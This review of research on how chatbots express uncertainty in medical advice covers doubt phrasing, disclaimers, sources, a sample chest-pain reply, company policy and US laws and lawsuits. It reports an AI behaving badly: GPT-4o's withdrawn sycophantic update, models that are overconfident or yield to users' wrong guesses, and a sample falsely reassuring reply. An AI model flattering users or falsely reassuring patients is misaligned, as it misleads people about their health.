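In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer unaided. Everyone could search the web. One group of 114 had no AI help, and the others saw AI answers, four right and four wrong, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. For one group, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which were wrong.

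People who saw only plain answers agreed with the chatbot 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. Among people who saw first-person doubt, agreement was lower, at 74.8%, and accuracy was higher, at 72.8%. Agreement was also lower and accuracy higher with impersonal doubt, but not significantly. Because the questions had only two possible answers, readers can work out from the published accuracy figures how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

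| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, no doubt in this answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, doubt in this answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no doubt in this answer | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, doubt in this answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

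The first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers than the plain group even when the answer contained no expression of doubt. Seeing doubt in some answers may have prompted people to check all of them more carefully. The first-person group reported searching the web and reading linked sources somewhat more often, but neither difference was significant. The analysis of right and wrong answers was also exploratory, so the improvement in telling them apart needs further testing.

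Within the first-person group, doubt lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0, while d′ hardly changed, as one would expect from doubt placed at random. At these rates, if a chatbot that is right 90% of the time added such doubt to 100 answers, people would follow about 0.8 fewer wrong answers and reject 2.7 more right ones. The doubt would help overall only if following a wrong answer were more than about 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 7 times.

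Expressing doubt seems compatible with warmth. Ratings of the chatbot's ability, good intentions and honesty averaged 3.90 out of 5 with plain answers and 3.86 with first-person doubt, which was not a significant difference. But people wanted to use the chatbot less when it expressed doubt (2.91 compared with 3.25), and one called it "very non-committal". A company could therefore lose customers by having its chatbot express doubt, even though this made users more accurate.

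The people without AI did best, with 74.2% of their answers right, because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If acceptance rates stayed the same, plain chatbot answers would start to help once the chatbot was right about three-quarters of the time.

How an answer expresses confidence strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The first opening is therefore a poor choice for advice that is usually right, because people rarely rely on it.

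### Matching the doubt to the error

Later experiments tested whether more precise signals of doubt work better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score, a score for each step of its reasoning, or red shading on doubtful words.

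| Display of uncertainty | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

No display reduced acceptance of wrong answers or made people more accurate. The shading significantly raised overall agreement with the model, though a warning should lower it. People who saw a score for each step checked less, opening links for 32% of questions compared with 56% in the plain group. They may have felt that the scores made checking unnecessary.

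The scores were probably part of the problem, because language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Showing people such scores can make them more confident with almost no gain in accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answers and then answered again. Those who also saw the model's confidence ended up 84.5% confident and 69.9% accurate, compared with 77.7% and 69.0% for those who saw only its answers.

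An AI's expressions of doubt work much better when they appear only on its errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge whether an AI had picked the puzzle piece that a person had described. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell them from right ones. When the messages also described each piece precisely, and expressed doubt only about choices the researchers knew were wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

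A real chatbot has no answer key to show where it should express doubt. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty to decide this, the benefit disappeared and the doubt could do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty was higher for a wrong choice than for a right one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Models' internal probabilities may be a better guide on other subjects, as they were for Steyvers and colleagues' exam and trivia questions. Before displaying a model's doubts about health advice to patients, a developer would have to establish that those doubts are greater when the advice is wrong.

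Newer models also seldom ask for clarification when they need it. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. If a patient leaves out a medicine or a symptom, the chatbot needs to ask about it, because a general statement of doubt will not supply the missing detail.

### Disclaimers, sources and answering first

A disclaimer is easier to add than doubt about the specific claims that warrant it, but it is the same for every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer in a preregistered experiment with 400 people (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024). Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance that did not state the answer outright.

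These remedies reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. The disclaimer helped people decide when to follow the advice, but only on the logic questions. Withholding the direct answer made people better at relying on themselves when they should, but they took significantly longer. That delay may be acceptable for someone choosing a cold remedy, but not for someone with chest pain.

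The evidence on medical disclaimers is weaker. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts on medicine, finance and AI, and asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 out of 5 when the disclaimer was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so people evidently cannot report this influence reliably. One participant said that a disclaimer increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

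Giving people a source to check is more promising, if they use it. Liao and Sundar found that checking false health claims lowered belief in them, but a cue about checking did not. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, made checking easy by putting hospital discharge instructions beside a summary from GPT-4o. Half of the summaries were correct, and the rest had errors in three places. In experiments with 338 students and 563 online workers, participants trusted the correct summaries more. Bolding the key passages made no significant difference, even though it highlighted the details that needed checking.

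Ahmed and colleagues found that people who said they habitually relied on AI were worse at telling correct summaries from incorrect ones. They only measured this habit, so it may not have caused the difference. The finding is still a reason to test remedies on frequent users, who may behave differently from people who rarely consult a chatbot.

Checking can also reinforce good advice. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people with access to search results were more confident in their judgements of genuine AI answers than people without access. Greater confidence does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, but a patient who has confirmed sound advice may be more willing to act on it.

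A person can also form a view before seeing the chatbot's answer. Bo and colleagues had everyone do this, so their experiment cannot show whether it helped. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians were less likely to rely on the AI when they made their own diagnosis first. Deciding first could protect people from a wrong answer, but it could also make them stick with their own mistake. Most people in the German triage trial kept their first choice after seeing ChatGPT's advice, right or wrong.

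When a chatbot asks "What do you think is causing this?", the patient's reply may influence its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that both warm and ordinary models made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer. Patients could avoid this by writing down their guess without sharing it, and telling the chatbot all their symptoms.

### A warm and calibrated reply about chest pain

Suppose a 52-year-old writes that their chest has felt tight for half an hour, since a large dinner. They are scared and hope it is heartburn. The table compares a warm but falsely reassuring reply with a rewritten one.

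| Purpose | Falsely reassuring reply | Rewritten reply |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the fear | I'm so sorry, that sounds really scary! | Chest pain is frightening, and I can see why you're worried. |
| Name the next step | Try an antacid and take some slow breaths. | Please call 911 now. Don't drive yourself to hospital. |
| State the risk | The good news is that tightness after a big meal is usually just acid reflux. | Chest tightness that lasts this long could be a heart attack, and treatment works best when it starts quickly. |
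| Say what is uncertain | | I can't tell from your message whether this is your heart or heartburn, because they can feel alike. You need tests to find out. |

Both replies open with sympathy, but only the falsely reassuring one uses a comforting tone to support a claim about the patient's heart. The rewritten reply puts the next step right after the sympathy, so a frightened person sees it even if they stop reading there.

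The rewrite expresses doubt about the cause but not about what to do. "I'm not sure, but you might want to call 911" would be honest about the diagnosis but could discourage the person from calling. Telling them to go to hospital is right even if the cause turns out to be heartburn, because nobody can rule out a heart attack from a message.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a finding that models explained probabilities less often when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Listing every possible cause would not be a good substitute for that explanation. In Sim (2026), *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI*, the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy says that patients want relief from uncertainty, and that a long list can make them more anxious. He would tell someone waiting for a biopsy result not to think about it. That advice may be kind when waiting is safe,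 but the person with chest tightness needs to act.

A calibrated reply recommends going to hospital only when the symptoms warrant it. Suppose a healthy 24-year-old writes that one spot on their ribs has hurt when pressed since they moved a sofa two days ago, and that they have no other symptoms. The reply could acknowledge the worry, say that a strained muscle is the most likely cause, and explain that a chatbot cannot examine them. It could suggest seeing a doctor if the pain lasts, and calling an ambulance if they become breathless or the pain turns into pressure across the chest. Repeating the emergency advice from the table would needlessly frighten them.

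The format doesn't guarantee correct advice. A chatbot could say "I can't be certain" and then give the same wrong advice about antacids, and the admission might make the advice sound more trustworthy. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately express doubt to make false claims more persuasive. To test the rewritten reply properly, researchers would have to compare it with a neutral version of the same advice and also pair each tone with wrong advice.

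Developers can train or instruct a model to separate tone from content, as Shi et al. and Pulipaka et al. did with some success. The model can then comfort a patient while disagreeing with them.

### What companies do

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked positive, while some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer answers that take their side.

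OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its guidance around five values, including care as well as honesty and transparency. It also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, leaving more to the model's judgement. The chest-pain reply shows how a model could satisfy both values, by being kind about the fear and honest about the risk. However, the guidance describes what OpenAI intends, and only tests can establish whether its models follow it.

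ChatGPT lets users choose a personality to suit their taste, such as a friendly or an efficient one, so testing only the default version is not enough. Because instructions to be warm can lower a model's accuracy, a company should put the same medical questions to each personality and compare the errors. It should also test messages from frightened users, since the people who choose a friendly chatbot may be those who most want comfort.

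Telling people that a consumer health service is not for diagnosis makes its limits clear, but the experiments on disclaimers give little reason to expect this to stop people from following a wrong answer. In Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour. Break reminders may limit dependence, but they come too late for someone who follows a dangerous answer within a minute of asking.

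Health benchmarks can score accuracy separately from presentation. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses 5,000 conversations and criteria written by 262 physicians, and accuracy and communication quality are two of its five categories. But the overall score combines all the criteria, so it could rise because a model communicates better, even if it is no more accurate. Communication quality also covers things like clarity, length and structure more than warmth.

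HealthBench grades a model's answers but does not measure what readers do with them. A warm model and a neutral one could get the same accuracy score even if people accepted more of the warm model's mistakes. To detect this, companies would need to add tests with real people. The most useful result to publish would be how often people accept right and wrong answers from each version of a chatbot.

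### Laws and lawsuits

California has restricted how health chatbots may present themselves. Its rules against posing as a doctor or nurse had explicitly covered only people and corporations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) in October 2025. The law forbids AI developers and deployers from stating or implying that a licensed health professional is providing the system's answers, according to the National Law Review. A separate law, SB 243, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content.

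The ban on implying a licence addresses a real effect, since people trust the same text somewhat more when they think a doctor wrote it. But the results for Landrum and colleagues' "AI nurse" suggest that a medical title may add little trust if people know they are talking to a machine. The ban also does not require a chatbot to be less kind, so a chatbot that complies fully could still gently dismiss chest pain as heartburn.

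Telling people they are talking to an AI may not be enough either. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill quotes the psychologist Celeste Kidd, who argues that chatbots create an impression of reliability that is "very hard to break once cast". The experiments on source labels partly support her, because an AI label usually lowered trust only modestly.

Lawsuits in the United States now challenge both ChatGPT's advice and how it gives that advice. In July, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported a suit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who seek health advice. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company under their consumer protection laws. Levy reports that Iowa's complaint alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous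 medical advice and pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people.

Eight states argue in a lawsuit that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called the chatbot a "fake friend". OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

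These are allegations, and the suits also cover delusions, violence and suicide, so they are not a direct test of warm health advice. Experiments give some evidence that agreement raises trust, but much less that a warm tone leads people to follow dangerous medical advice. The states may not need to prove that second link, because a court could find that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety without deciding how much its tone influenced them.
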